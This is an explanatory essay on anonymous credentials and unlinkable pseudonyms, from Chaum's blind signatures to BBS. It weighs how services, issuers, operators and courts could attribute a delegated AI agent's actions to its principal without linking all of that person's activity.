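# Anonymous credentials and unlinkable pseudonyms for attributing the actions of delegated AI agents

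## What an agent's identifier reveals, and the cryptography that can hide it

An anonymous credential is a signed digital statement that lets its holder prove an issuer vouched for them, without revealing who they are or which earlier proofs were theirs. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s for people dealing with banks, shops and public offices. Many people now send AI agents, programs that carry out an instruction over many steps, to deal with these organisations for them. When an agent misuses an account or orders the wrong goods, there must be a way to find out who authorised it. The simplest way is to give each agent a permanent identifier tied to its owner, but anonymous credentials might serve the same purpose while revealing less about the owner.

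Maria, for example, has a chronic illness and is quietly looking for a new job. Her agent has three errands. It renews a prescription at a pharmacy for an injectable medicine that has to stay cold. It applies for posts in another city on a job board and asks the board to hide her profile from her present employer. It also has to find an airline flight that costs less than €150, allows the medicine in the cabin and lands before an interview at ten on Tuesday. It hands the flight search to a sub-agent, a second program that receives part of the agent's authority.

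Suppose the agent shows the same identifier, agent-7731, to all three companies. The airline alone learns that some customer travels with refrigerated medicine and must arrive by Tuesday morning. If it compares records with the other two, it also learns which medicine, which interview, and that Maria's employer is not supposed to know. Anyone who obtained leaked copies of the three databases could match the records by that identifier, even if the companies never cooperated.

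Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes nearly this case. Ordinary browsing records might show that someone visited several airline sites. Linked agent activity can also show the person's goal, their constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. No single participant needs all of that information, and Flanagan is concerned about identifiers that let services combine it.

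Even so, stable identifiers are being actively proposed. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reported in July that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, was joining a project to build a durable identity layer showing who stands behind an agent. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), industry practice already treats "no anonymous agents" as a baseline, with leading vendors registering every agent, binding it cryptographically to a verified human or organisational sponsor, and keeping its activity open to audit. Websites also have reasons to want stable identifiers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that can identify only an intermediary and not the user behind it, which leaves a site with little information for resolving a disputed order.

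### The parties

The principal is the person or company the agent acts for, in this case Maria. The issuer signs a credential, and could be, for instance, a bank that has checked her passport. The holder keeps the credential and makes proofs from it. In the older literature the holder is the user, but here it could be Maria's phone or the agent itself. The pharmacy, the job board and the airline are services, known as verifiers in cryptographic papers, which check a proof and decide whether to accept a request.

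Agents add a party that those papers lack. Cloudflare calls it the operator, as reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). The operator runs the agent as a managed service or consumer product, as Meta does with Muse. An operator that hosts Maria's agent can watch all three errands, whether or not the services can link them.

### A different name for each organisation

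In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned of a "dossier society" in which computers infer people's habits and associations from ordinary consumer transactions. He traced the danger to universal identifying numbers, because anyone can link the files that different organisations keep under the same number. He proposed that each person instead use a different "digital pseudonym" with each organisation, chosen at random by a card-sized computer that the person owns and controls. The person might use one pseudonym for a single shop purchase and keep another for as long as a bank account stayed open.

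Separate pseudonyms make it harder for one organisation to rely on what another says about a person. *Pseudonym Systems* (Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a patient, Bob, whose doctor and insurer know him by different pseudonyms. The doctor gives Bob a credential asserting that he is in good health. Bob has to convince the insurer that he holds this credential without revealing the pseudonym the doctor uses, so that the doctor and insurer cannot combine their databases.

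Chaum's solution is easiest to follow as a procedure with paper envelopes. Bob writes all his pseudonyms on one slip and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. The envelope's window shows only 523, the pseudonym the doctor knows him by. The doctor stamps a repeating pattern across the outside, and the carbon paper copies it onto the whole slip. Bob then moves the slip to a new envelope whose window shows only 965, the pseudonym the insurer knows him by, and the part of the pattern beside it. The insurer can see that the person it knows as 965 has the doctor's stamp, but it learns nothing about 523.

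To stop people from collecting extra identities, Chaum gives each organisation one zone on the slip, with room for a single pseudonym, and has an "is-a-person" organisation sign at most one slip per thumbprint. He also describes extensions that hold people accountable for abuse under any of their pseudonyms. In his design, the owner of the card computer must enter a secret number before every transaction. An agent that works unattended acts without this consent, so a service needs other evidence that the principal authorised the request.

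### Signatures, commitments and proofs

Four cryptographic tools replace the paper. The examples below use numbers small enough to check by hand, and far too small to be safe.

A **digital signature** is a value that only the owner of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Chaum compares the two keys to the halves of a codebook of randomly paired words. The signer encodes a message with the front half, which she keeps, and the recipient decodes it with the back half. In the RSA scheme, signing and checking each raise a number to a power and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. With a private power of 7, a public power of 3 and a divisor of 33, the signature on the message 5 is 5⁷ mod 33 = 14, and anyone can check it by computing 14³ mod 33 = 5.

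A signature can also be used to track someone. If Maria's bank signs a statement about her and her agent shows it to both the pharmacy and the job board, all three have the same signature on file and can use it to link their records about her.

*Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) introduced the **blind signature** for electronic money. It prevents the signer from linking a signature to the request that produced it. Suppose Maria's device needs a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, raises it to the public power, 3, to get 8, and multiplies 8 by 5 to get 40, which is 7 mod 33. The bank sees only the 7 and returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The device divides 28 by its random 2 to get 14, the ordinary signature on 5. When the bank later sees the pair 5 and 14, it cannot tell that they came from the 7 it signed, because every usable message has a random number that would have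 turned it into 7. For the message 10, that number is 16.

The bank does not see what it signs, so Chaum's bank keeps a separate key for each meaning, such as "worth one dollar". Blinding stops the bank from linking a signing to a later showing, but it does not stop two showings from being linked. A service that receives the same signed number twice will recognise it, and Chaum's bank relies on this to catch people who spend a note twice.

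A **commitment** fixes a value without revealing it, much as a sealed bid does. Maria's device commits to a secret value *a* by choosing a random *r* and publishing 2ᵃ × 3ʳ mod 23. With *a* = 4 and *r* = 2, the result is 6. This hides the 4 completely, because *a* = 5 with *r* = 6 also gives 6, as does every other possible *a* with some *r*. The commitment must also bind Maria to her choice. In this toy case she could cheat by finding a second pair, but there is no known feasible way to do this with numbers hundreds of digits long, provided nobody knows which power of the first base gives the second. Lysyanskaya and colleagues build pseudonyms from commitments that combine the user's keys with fresh randomness for each organisation, so the pseudonyms look unrelated.

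A **zero-knowledge proof of knowledge** convinces a service that the prover knows a secret meeting some stated condition, and gives the service nothing else. In 2001 Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, wrote such proofs in a notation that became common. The statement PK{(α, β) : y = gᵅhᵝ} means that the prover knows two numbers α and β that make the equation true; Greek letters stand for what stays secret, and the service knows the rest. Maria's device can prove in this way that it knows what is inside the commitment 6:

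1. The device picks two random numbers, 1 and 3, and sends 2¹ × 3³ mod 23 = 8.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, 2.
3. The device answers with 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. (Answers count modulo 11, because the powers of 2 and 3 repeat after eleven steps.)
4. The service checks that 2⁹ × 3⁷ and 8 × 6² leave the same remainder. Both leave 12.

A cheat who guessed the challenge in advance could prepare a first message to fit it, but the guess would be right only one time in eleven here and almost never with numbers of realistic size. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message must know the secret. If the challenge had been 5 instead of 2, the device's first answer would have been 10 instead of 9, and (10 − 9) ÷ (5 − 2) modulo 11 gives the hidden value, 4. The service can't do this calculation because it gets only one answer. Its record of the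 exchange doesn't help either, because anybody could choose the challenge and the answers first and then work out a first message that fits. If the service picks its challenges at random, a record forged this way looks the same as a real one.

Together, these tools achieve what the window envelope does. In the general construction by Lysyanskaya and colleagues, Bob proves that he knows the doctor's signature on some pseudonym, and that this pseudonym contains the same keys as the one the insurer knows. He never hands over the signature, so the insurer has nothing to match against the doctor's files. That construction was too slow to use, but Camenisch and Lysyanskaya gave the first practical system in which a holder can show one credential any number of times, unlinkably and without going back to the issuer.

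### Unlinkable by whom

Unlinkability means that a given set of observers cannot tell whether two showings, or two pseudonyms, belong to the same holder. In the formal test, the observers see two showings that reveal the same facts and are equally likely to come from one holder or from two. Even using everything they have recorded, their chance of answering correctly must differ from one half by only a negligible amount. Lysyanskaya and colleagues set the same requirement for a user's pseudonyms, which nobody should be able to link better than by random guessing.

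The definition is incomplete unless it names the observers. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, distinguishes several cases in RFC 9901, its November 2025 specification of the SD-JWT credential format. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) makes similar distinctions.

| Observers | What they must not be able to tell | In Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| One service | Whether two showings came from one holder | The airline receives two fare enquiries |
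| Several services together | Whether they are dealing with the same holder | The pharmacy and the job board compare records |
| The issuer alone | Where a holder uses the credential | The bank wonders which sites Maria's agent visits |
| The issuer and services together | Which holder made a given showing | The pharmacy sends its records to the bank |

Slamanig considers collusion between issuer and services the more realistic threat. A format can pass the easier tests but fail to prevent linking under such collusion, as SD-JWT does, because its holder gives the issuer's signature to the service, which can forward it to the issuer. In 1985, Chaum claimed a stronger property than any in the table. He held that even a conspiracy of all organisations, tapping every communication line and with unlimited computing power, could not link pseudonyms in his systems. That claim requires untraceable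 messages as well as blind signatures, and Slamanig likewise assumes that some other tool hides network addresses.

A credential cannot hide what its holder chooses to disclose. If the pharmacy and the airline both record Maria's full name and date of birth, they can match her on those. If she discloses less, her protection depends on the anonymity set, the group of holders who could have given the same proof. Maria may be one of millions of people who can prove they are adults, but one of only three who can prove they are adults in her town with a prescription for a rare medicine.

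### Anonymous, pseudonymous and identified agents

Maria's errands allow different levels of anonymity. The sub-agent can ask for fares anonymously, with no link between requests. The job board needs to recognise a returning applicant, so the agent acts there under a pseudonym, which Slamanig describes as an intentional exception to unlinkability at a single service. The agent has to identify Maria to buy the ticket, because the airline needs the name in her passport.

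A record can attribute an action to an agent, meaning the software or the running copy of it that performed the action, or to the principal on whose authority the agent acted. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a case where only the agent is in doubt. Administrators of an Amazon cloud account know who the engineer is, but want to separate her actions from those of an agent on her laptop. Coding agents leave session identifiers in the settings they pass to other programs, and an identity provider can copy those identifiers into the token behind each log entry.

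Public websites usually have the opposite problem, since they can see the agent but not the person. Rijo reports that Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one abusive user without affecting others on the same agent. Whether such a value protects Maria depends on how the operator computes it. If it were the same at every site, services could use it to link her activity, just as they could with agent-7731. Using a different value for each site would prevent this, though the operator could still link them.

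Identifying an agent does not establish who is responsible for its actions. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, notes that anyone with access can copy an agent's model file or access key, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. Standards bodies mostly give agents the same kind of fixed name as other server software, and some proposals add a "dual-identity" credential that binds the agent to its human or organisational owner. But as Flanagan points out, a service does not necessarily need to know who gave an agent permission to check that it may perform an action. If the sub-agent books a €400 flight, the airline can find the fault by attributing the booking to the agent, but it must attribute the booking to a principal to settle who pays.

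## Deciding who must be able to link an agent's actions, and who must not

If the sub-agent books a €400 flight, somebody has to be able to link the booking to Maria. It need not be the airline, and there is no reason for it to be the job board. Designing a credential system therefore starts with listing everyone who might see her agent's activity and deciding what each of them may link. The choice of cryptographic tools comes later because it depends on those decisions.

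### Four needs behind "accountability"

People who want agents to be accountable usually want at least one of four things, and only the last requires anyone's real identity.

The simplest reason to link an agent's actions is to recognise the agent when it returns. When Maria's agent comes back to the job board, the board has to show it the applications it filed last week and hide them from everyone else. A per-service pseudonym, which the agent uses only on that board, is enough.

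Services also need to check an agent's authority. An airline can verify a permission without learning who granted it, and sometimes knowing who granted it does not help. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician's agent that enters a telemedicine portal with basic login details. The portal assumes that the agent can do whatever a physician can, and opens all the patient's records to it, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. A statement of the agent's limits would have let the portal flag the case for human review, whereas more reliable proof of the physician's identity would not have helped.

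Stopping abuse doesn't require identifying the abuser. Suppose an agent reserves forty seats on a flight and lets every reservation lapse. The airline wants to block the agent and be sure its operator cannot return a minute later under a new pseudonym. It can use rate-limit tokens and blocklists, which can work on credentials whose holders stay anonymous.

Finding a liable party does require an identity, because a court cannot order a pseudonym to pay €400. There must therefore be a means of tracing, which is revealing the principal behind a pseudonymous action under set conditions. The airline does not need Maria's name in advance for this purpose, provided that someone can obtain it later for that booking.

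Some transactions, such as buying a ticket or renewing a prescription, require a name whether or not an agent is involved. Flanagan also mentions commercial reasons for identifying agents, since an agent that compares prices and pays without seeing an advertisement is a problem for some business models. But a shop can learn that its customer is an agent without learning whose agent it is.

### What a court can act on

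*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* distinguishes four conceptions of accountability. Transparency lets operators or the public watch what agents do. Reputation gives each agent a public record that others consult before dealing with it. Prevention uses permissions and other constraints to block harmful actions. Attribution makes it possible to trace a harmful action to a particular person or company.

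The paper argues that only attribution carries legal force. Someone can monitor an anonymous agent closely and still have nobody to sue. A ruined reputation does not compensate the person who was cheated. Every preventive system misses some harms, and the people harmed need a remedy afterwards.

The paper's definition of attribution requires a path from an action to one specific principal, rather than a probable match. The path must work whenever someone lawfully invokes it and stay closed otherwise. Its first link connects the action to the agent, for example through a signature on the booking request, and its second connects the agent to its principal. A court combines the two links to trace the action to the principal.

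The thesis covers only actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, and it assumes that accountability means having someone to sue. A deposit lodged in advance could compensate the airline without anyone learning Maria's name. If the law made operators liable for the agents they run, the airline could instead sue the operator, which it can already identify. Neither would be enough for serious or deliberate harm, where the loss may exceed any deposit and the person who intended the harm should answer for it, so a system meant for general use still needs tracing.

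Tracing can also reach the wrong person. Someone planning a fraud may pay or coerce a stranger, whom the paper calls a straw principal, into registering the agent. The system then works as designed but traces the agent to the stranger. The paper describes a Chinese national system, due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, in which a person passes an identity and face check once and can then register any number of agents, so a fraudster has to recruit only one person. The paper predicts a black market in verified accounts, as every earlier real-name scheme has produced one. It is not a neutral source on tracing, because its lead author runs a company that co-developed the system and holds shares in the venture operating it, and its other authors work for state bodies, including two that operate it.

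### The case for "no anonymous agents"

If only a legal authority can trace an agent, its victims are worse off than if the agent carried a name. Suppose another person's agent applies for jobs in Maria's name, and one application reaches her current employer. If every agent on the job board carried a verified name, the board could tell her lawyer that afternoon who was behind it. If only an authority can trace the agent, Maria has to persuade it to open a case, and she may lose her job while she waits. Many people would not try to get a case opened over a €400 ticket. The Chinese system has this drawback by design, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* presents it as a trade-off for keeping identities from businesses.

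Names also support the other conceptions of accountability. If a website bans a pseudonymous agent, the agent's owner can register a new one. Bad reviews stay with the abandoned agent, and a person who has cheated ten services looks like a newcomer to the eleventh. The paper acknowledges that its design weakens bans and reputation in this way. The registry can partly fix this by cutting off all of one person's agents without naming the person, but only government agencies may ask it to.

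International rules against money laundering are another precedent. They require banks to know who their customers are, and anonymous bank accounts have disappeared. An agent can also spend money and enter into contracts, and the person responsible for it is harder to find because it costs little to create and works across many organisations. It would be odd to have weaker requirements for identifying the person behind an agent than for identifying the holder of the account it pays from.

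Security specialists also object to anonymity. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, has allowed any program to register itself with a server and obtain credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls the resulting mass of anonymous clients a critical security flaw. But "anonymous" here means that nobody has vouched for the programs, whereas an issuer has vouched for the holder of an anonymous credential.

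These arguments show that someone must be able to reach the principal and that a banned principal must stay banned, but not that every service needs the principal's name beforehand. A job board that could name the impostor that afternoon could also reveal Maria's job search to her employer, as could a thief who copied its database. Verified names also would not stop straw principals. The strongest argument against anonymity is that it delays help for victims, and how much this matters depends on how quickly and cheaply a principal can be traced for a small claim.

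### What each observer may link in Maria's case

The table below gives each observer only the links that one of the four needs, or the transaction itself, requires.

| Observer | May link | Must not be able to link |
|---|---|---|
| One service: the airline | The booking, its payment and any later changes | The booking to earlier fare enquiries, or those enquiries to one another |
| Colluding services: the pharmacy, job board and airline | Records in which Maria has given more than one of them her name | Anything else, such as fare enquiries and job searches |
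| The issuer: her bank | The credential to Maria, whom it identified | The credential to any use of it, even with the services' records |
| The agent platform: an operator hosting her agent | All three errands, because it carries them out | Any errand, if the agent runs on her own phone instead |
| The sub-agent | Its own fare enquiries and the limits on the trip | The trip to Maria's name, her prescription or her job search |
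| A tracing authority | One disputed action to Maria, once the set conditions are met | Her other actions |

The protection in the second row is limited, because no credential can stop the pharmacy and the airline from matching Maria's name. But a credential can avoid adding a second link, so that her name at the airline is linked to one ticket and not to a week of searches. The job board can know her by a pseudonym until she sends an application that names her.

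If Maria pays by card, her bank still learns about the ticket and the medicine from the payments, however well the credential hides its use. An issuer that does not also handle her money would not see those payments.

The operator's row depends on where the agent runs. In the Chinese system, agents run on the principal's own computer, phone or cloud account, so its designers do not treat a hosting platform as an adversary. Someone who uses a hosted agent is not protected from its operator in this way.

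Filling in the sub-agent's row also changes how Maria's agent should divide the work. A sub-agent can search for flights without knowing who will travel, but issuing a ticket requires the name on the passport. The sub-agent could hold a seat and let Maria's agent enter the name. It also doesn't need to know about the interview, only the latest time the flight can land.

The last row is the hardest to enforce. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* treats as its central adversary an authority that oversteps its powers and could trace people without due process or in bulk. A single trace reveals more when an agent uses the same identifier for everything. Once a court learns that agent-7731 is Maria's, it can link every record under that identifier to her. If the agent uses separate pseudonyms, the court can trace the booking to Maria without also identifying her other records.

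### How much of the activity to record

Besides deciding who may link records, a designer must decide how many records there should be. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls the set of actions that leave a verified, stored record tied to an agent's identity the "accountability surface". The designer can set it at different levels. Suppose the sub-agent connects to the airline, asks for thirty fares, exchanges a few messages about luggage and books a seat for €400.

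| Attribution | What the airline keeps | What it can prove later | What it can link if the agent's identifier never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary server logs | Nothing about which agent acted | Only what the logs give away, such as a network address |
| Per session | One proof, made on connecting | That this agent opened the session | This session and the agent's other sessions |
| Per call | A proof with each request | That this agent sent the booking request | Every fare enquiry and booking, one by one |
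| Per message | A signature on each message as well | The exact words in which the agent accepted the fare | The same, plus a signed transcript that others can check |

Finer attribution gives stronger evidence. With per-session attribution, someone could argue that another program took over the agent's connection and sent the €400 request. Attaching a proof to the request itself resolves this doubt. Finer attribution can also make revocation, which makes a credential unusable, take effect sooner. If the airline checks a proof with every call, a revoked agent fails at its next call, whereas an agent checked only on connecting may be able to finish the session.

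With more records, the airline can also link more actions, and the Chinese system allows this. It attributes actions per call at services that require accountability and lets other services accept calls without proof. Each service keeps its records for later audits or court cases, so courts can demand a history of which agents called the service and when. Some harms leave no such record because the agent causes them outside any call that carries a proof or signature, so the victim has to rely on ordinary evidence.

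The actions in the table's last column are linkable because the identifier is repeated. With an anonymous credential, the agent could produce a fresh proof for each call. A tracing authority could then trace any call to Maria, but the airline could not link any two calls to each other. That would reduce the trade-off between strong evidence and privacy, though signed messages would still be sensitive. If the pharmacy kept signed messages and its files leaked, anyone could verify what the agent had written about Maria's medicine.

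Maria can use different settings for different kinds of call. Fare enquiries can go without attribution because the airline loses little if one is untraceable. Holding a seat costs the airline something and buying one creates a contract, so each of those calls should carry a proof.

### What current designs let observers link

Many designs for agent identity build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token representing this permission and sends it with each request.

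South and colleagues extend OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, with delegation credentials that let a service check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has allowed the action. The authorisation has to be cryptographically linked to the person's digital identity, which could be an email account, a more robust form of digital identity, or a user account within an organisation. If all three credentials are linked to Maria's email address and the services can see it, the pharmacy and the job board can match their records as easily as they could with agent-7731. Using a different account at each service would remove that link, but the credential can also contain a unique identifier for the agent, which would have to change too.

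South and colleagues propose separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and private life, so that an assistant doesn't use information from work documents to fill in personal forms. This separation restricts what the agent may do, but because each credential still encodes the delegating user, it does not necessarily prevent services from combining their records about that user.

Services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own. South wants to replace this with "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent proves the scope of its authority and remains distinct from the person it represents. This makes it easier to settle a dispute over who clicked "buy", but the service may now hold two identifiers, one for Maria and one for her agent. South also recommends that servers leave authentication to a dedicated identity provider. This works particularly well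 inside a company, where the employer may well want to govern its staff's agents from one place. But if Maria relied on a single provider for her three errands, the provider could follow all of them, and she would need to add a row for it to her table.

Binding Agent ID, a 2025 proposal, uses cryptographic proofs to tie an agent's program code to the user who deployed it, and treats the program file as an identity. Any service able to read the tie to Maria could single her out. The file alone would not be enough, because thousands of people might run the same one.

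Services can link an agent's actions without knowing its principal's name if another identifier stays constant. In the Chinese system, no business learns who an agent's principal is, and tracing the principal requires separate records from two government agencies. But each agent has a public identifier, similar to an email address, that it uses at every service. Maria's pharmacy, job board and airline could pool their records under it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges this, and adds that the contents of such a profile can reveal the owner, as when an agent books appointments for one household. Sub-agents can make this worse, because those that share their parent's connector to the system also share its signing key. Services could then link a sub-agent's calls to those of Maria's main agent, but nobody could prove from the signatures which of the two had booked the €400 flight.

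*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal before the IETF, is designed to link agents' actions. It describes a dispute much like Maria's. A user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's agent, and the result is a business-class ticket that the user cannot cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents was at fault.

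The proposed solution is for every participant to record its own part and attach a shared trace identifier to each record. A sample record of an agent adding a calendar entry lists the trace as "trace-abc", the agent as "agent-42" and the user as "user-123". When the agent delegates, another record lists the sub-agent, its permissions and when they expire. An auditor can later assemble the records and compare what the user asked for with what each agent did, without trusting any of the agents.

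If Maria gave her agent all three errands in one instruction, a single trace identifier might reach the pharmacy, the job board and the airline. Three separate instructions could produce three traces, but an unchanged "user-123" would still connect them. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifier needed to correlate records across services also exposes the user's activity there, and that the trace reveals roughly how large a task is and who took part in it earlier.

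The proposal is at an early stage. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an exploratory session at the IETF, which declined the request in July. The IETF did hold a session at its November meeting in San Francisco, with half an hour on the agenda for open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group.

The draft already contains remedies that would bring it closer to Maria's table. If nobody needs to correlate records, each service could receive a different identifier. If an auditor needs to correlate them but the service doesn't, the sender could encrypt the identifier so that only the auditor can read it. A company could also replace the list of earlier participants with an opaque value before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key. Encrypting the identifier would let the airline supply its records for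 a refund dispute without being able to match them with the pharmacy's. The auditor could still link everything under the same trace, so Maria's agent would need a separate trace for each errand to prevent an inquiry into the flight from exposing her prescription.

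## Issuing a credential and showing parts of it without being recognised

Maria's bank has checked her passport and is willing to vouch for her. Companies could use any signature her agent sent them to match their records, so the agent has to convince each company that the bank's signature exists without sending it. Each time the agent does this is called a showing.

### One visit to the issuer

Earlier designs could do this, but with serious drawbacks. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya note that one needed a partly trusted third party in every transaction. Designs fast enough for practical use required the holder to get a new signature from the issuer for each additional unlinkable showing. An agent asking an airline for thirty fares would have needed thirty signatures, but it needs only one with the system the two proposed in 2001.

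Their definition of security compares the real system with an imaginary one in which all messages pass through a perfectly honest intermediary, T. When the bank grants Maria a credential, T records it. When she wants to show it to the job board, T checks its records and tells the board only that the person in this session has a credential from the bank, so the board learns nothing else. T would refuse anyone who tried to use a credential they were never granted.

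The real system has no T, and it counts as secure if dishonest parties gain nothing from T's absence. For every efficient attacker who controls some of the real participants, there must be an attacker in the imaginary world who controls the same ones, such that no efficient test can use what the participants and the attacker report at the end to distinguish the two worlds. If the pharmacy and the bank could together recognise Maria in the real system, they could report a match that no attacker in the imaginary world could make, and a test would detect the difference.

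The protection in this definition also has a limit. If only one person collects a credential from the bank on Tuesday morning, and someone shows one to the job board a minute later, the bank and the board could guess that this was the same person, even in T's world.

With a 1,024-bit modulus (about 300 digits), showing a credential takes three messages and about 22 exponentiations, each of which raises one very long number to the power of another. *Design and Implementation of the idemix Anonymous Credential System* (Camenisch and Van Herreweghen, 2002) describes a Java prototype and puts the computation for a showing at that of a few ordinary RSA signatures. Security engineers now consider 1,024 bits too short, and longer numbers make every step slower.

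### A signature designed to stay hidden

In 2002 Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols*, presented the underlying signature as a separate tool. The signer publishes a modulus n, which is the product of two secret primes, and three numbers a, b and c. A signature on a message m consists of a prime e, a random number s and a number v that satisfy

vᵉ = aᵐ bˢ c mod n

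Anyone can check this equation. The signer makes it true by choosing e and s and then taking an e-th root, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes. The security proof relies on the strong RSA assumption, which is that nobody without the primes can feasibly find a root of a given number, even if they can choose which root.

The bank can sign a value without ever seeing it. Maria needs this because her credential contains her master secret, which ties her credentials and pseudonyms together, and the bank could impersonate her if it learned this secret. Suppose the master secret is 5, n is 7 × 11 = 77, and a, b and c are 4, 9 and 25.

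1. Maria's device picks a random number, 1, and sends the commitment 4⁵ × 9¹ mod 77 = 53. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows both exponents and that they lie in the permitted range.
2. The bank picks the prime 17 and its own random number, 2, and computes 53 × 9² × 25 mod 77 = 64.
3. The bank takes the 17th root of 64. Because it knows the factors 7 and 11, it can work out that raising these numbers to the power of 8 undoes raising them to the power of 17. It computes 64⁸ mod 77 = 36 and sends back 17, 2 and 36.
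4. The device adds the two random numbers and now has the signature e = 17, s = 3, v = 36. It can check that 36¹⁷ and 4⁵ × 9³ × 25 both leave 64.

Unlike in Chaum's blind signature, the bank knows v and e and would recognise them if it saw them again, so the device has to hide them at every showing.

The device hides v by multiplying it by a random power of another public number, g. If g is 16, the device might send the pharmacy 36 × 16¹ mod 77 = 37 and the job board 36 × 16⁶ mod 77 = 15. There are fifteen values that v could have had, and each gives 37 when multiplied by some power of 16 mod 77, so the pharmacy learns nothing about v from the 37.

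If w is the random power, the masked number v gʷ satisfies (v gʷ)ᵉ = aᵐ bˢ c gᵉʷ. The device proves that it knows exponents that make this true, using the same kind of exchange as for opening a commitment. It must also prove that the exponent of g is e times w and that e lies in a permitted interval. Without the interval condition, anyone could forge a signature by setting e = 1 and v = aᵐ bˢ c.

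The same method works for several attributes if each has its own base in place of the single a. The service computes the factors for the attributes it can see, and the device proves that it knows the rest. In this way the holder can reveal some signed attributes, or facts about them, and hide the others, which is called selective disclosure. In an example from Camenisch and Van Herreweghen, a user whose credential gives her age as 55 proves only that she is over 18.

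An agent can also compute the challenge itself instead of waiting for the service to send one. It does this by hashing its first message, which reduces the message to a short fingerprint that the agent cannot predict or steer. If the agent includes the booking request in the hash, the proof also serves as a signature on that request by someone who holds a credential from the bank. Including a random number that the airline has just supplied prevents anyone from replaying the proof later.

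### Maria's credential in BBS

Standards bodies now favour BBS, a scheme that uses much shorter numbers and is named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, who published it in 2004. It uses points on elliptic curves. A computer can add these points together and multiply them by whole numbers, but it can't feasibly recover the whole number from the multiplied point.

Suppose the bank signs five attributes for Maria, and her agent reveals two of them to the job board.

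| Attribute | Value | What the job board sees |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Master secret | Hidden, from the bank as well |
| m₂ | Name | Hidden |
| m₃ | Date of birth | Hidden |
| m₄ | Country of residence | Revealed |
| m₅ | Month in which the credential expires | Revealed |

Tessaro (2026), in *A Tale of BBS Credentials*, sets out the scheme in the following form. The bank's private key is a random number x. Its public key is X = xG′, where G′ is a fixed public point. There are further public points G and H₁ to H₅, one H for each attribute. To sign, the bank computes

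B = G + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + m₃H₃ + m₄H₄ + m₅H₅

It then picks a random number e and divides B by x − e to get a point A. The signature is the pair (A, e), which is 80 bytes however many attributes there are.

Checking it requires a pairing, a function that takes one point from each of two groups and lets a multiplier move between them, so that pair(kP, Q) = pair(P, kQ). The signature is valid if

pair(A, X − eG′) = pair(B, G′)

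The left side equals pair((x − e)A, G′), and (x − e)A is B if the bank computed A correctly. Anyone can therefore confirm, without knowing x, that the bank divided by x − e.

Maria's device sends the bank a commitment to the master secret, with a proof that the commitment is well formed. The bank adds this commitment to the sum instead of m₁H₁. The random number in the commitment stays in the credential as one more hidden value, which the formulas here leave out.

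Some signature schemes let a holder turn one valid signature into another on the same attributes. BBS doesn't, because e cannot change. The device has to mask A and keep e inside a proof:

1. It picks a new random number r and sends two points, P = rA and Q = r(B + eA).
2. The job board checks that pair(P, X) = pair(Q, G′), which is true only if Q is x times P.
3. The device proves that it knows numbers α, β, m₁, m₂ and m₃ for which G + m₄H₄ + m₅H₅ = αQ + βP − m₁H₁ − m₂H₂ − m₃H₃. The board computes the left side itself from the country and expiry month that it has seen.

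An honest device uses α = 1/r and β = −e/r. Anyone else who knows five such numbers must also hold a valid signature, because αP and −β/α then satisfy the bank's equation.

Two showings are unlinkable because r is new each time, which makes P equally likely to be any point in the group apart from zero. The bank can't use its record of A to identify the credential, because for every credential it has issued, some r turns that credential's A into this P. Q doesn't help the bank either, since it is always x times P and the bank could have computed it alone. The rest of the showing is a zero-knowledge proof.

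### What is guaranteed, and against whom

Forgery and linking are different attacks, and the defences against them rest on different assumptions.

| Guarantee | Against whom | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove attributes that the bank did not sign | Any number of holders who pool their credentials | The bank keeps x secret, and a problem called q-SDH is hard |
| Nobody can link two showings that reveal the same facts | All services and the bank together, with any amount of computing power | The device uses fresh randomness, and other holders share those facts and the same issuer key |
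| Nobody learns a hidden attribute | The same | The device uses fresh randomness |

In the q-SDH problem, an attacker receives the points G, xG, x²G and so on up to the q-th power of x, and has to find a number e and the point G/(x − e). The value of q grows with the number of signatures the bank has issued, so forgery becomes somewhat easier as the bank signs more. On the curve that most designs use, Tessaro puts the best possible security at 120 bits, so an attack takes about 2¹²⁰ steps. For BBS, this falls to 104 bits after a very large number of signatures, which is still far beyond any attacker's reach.

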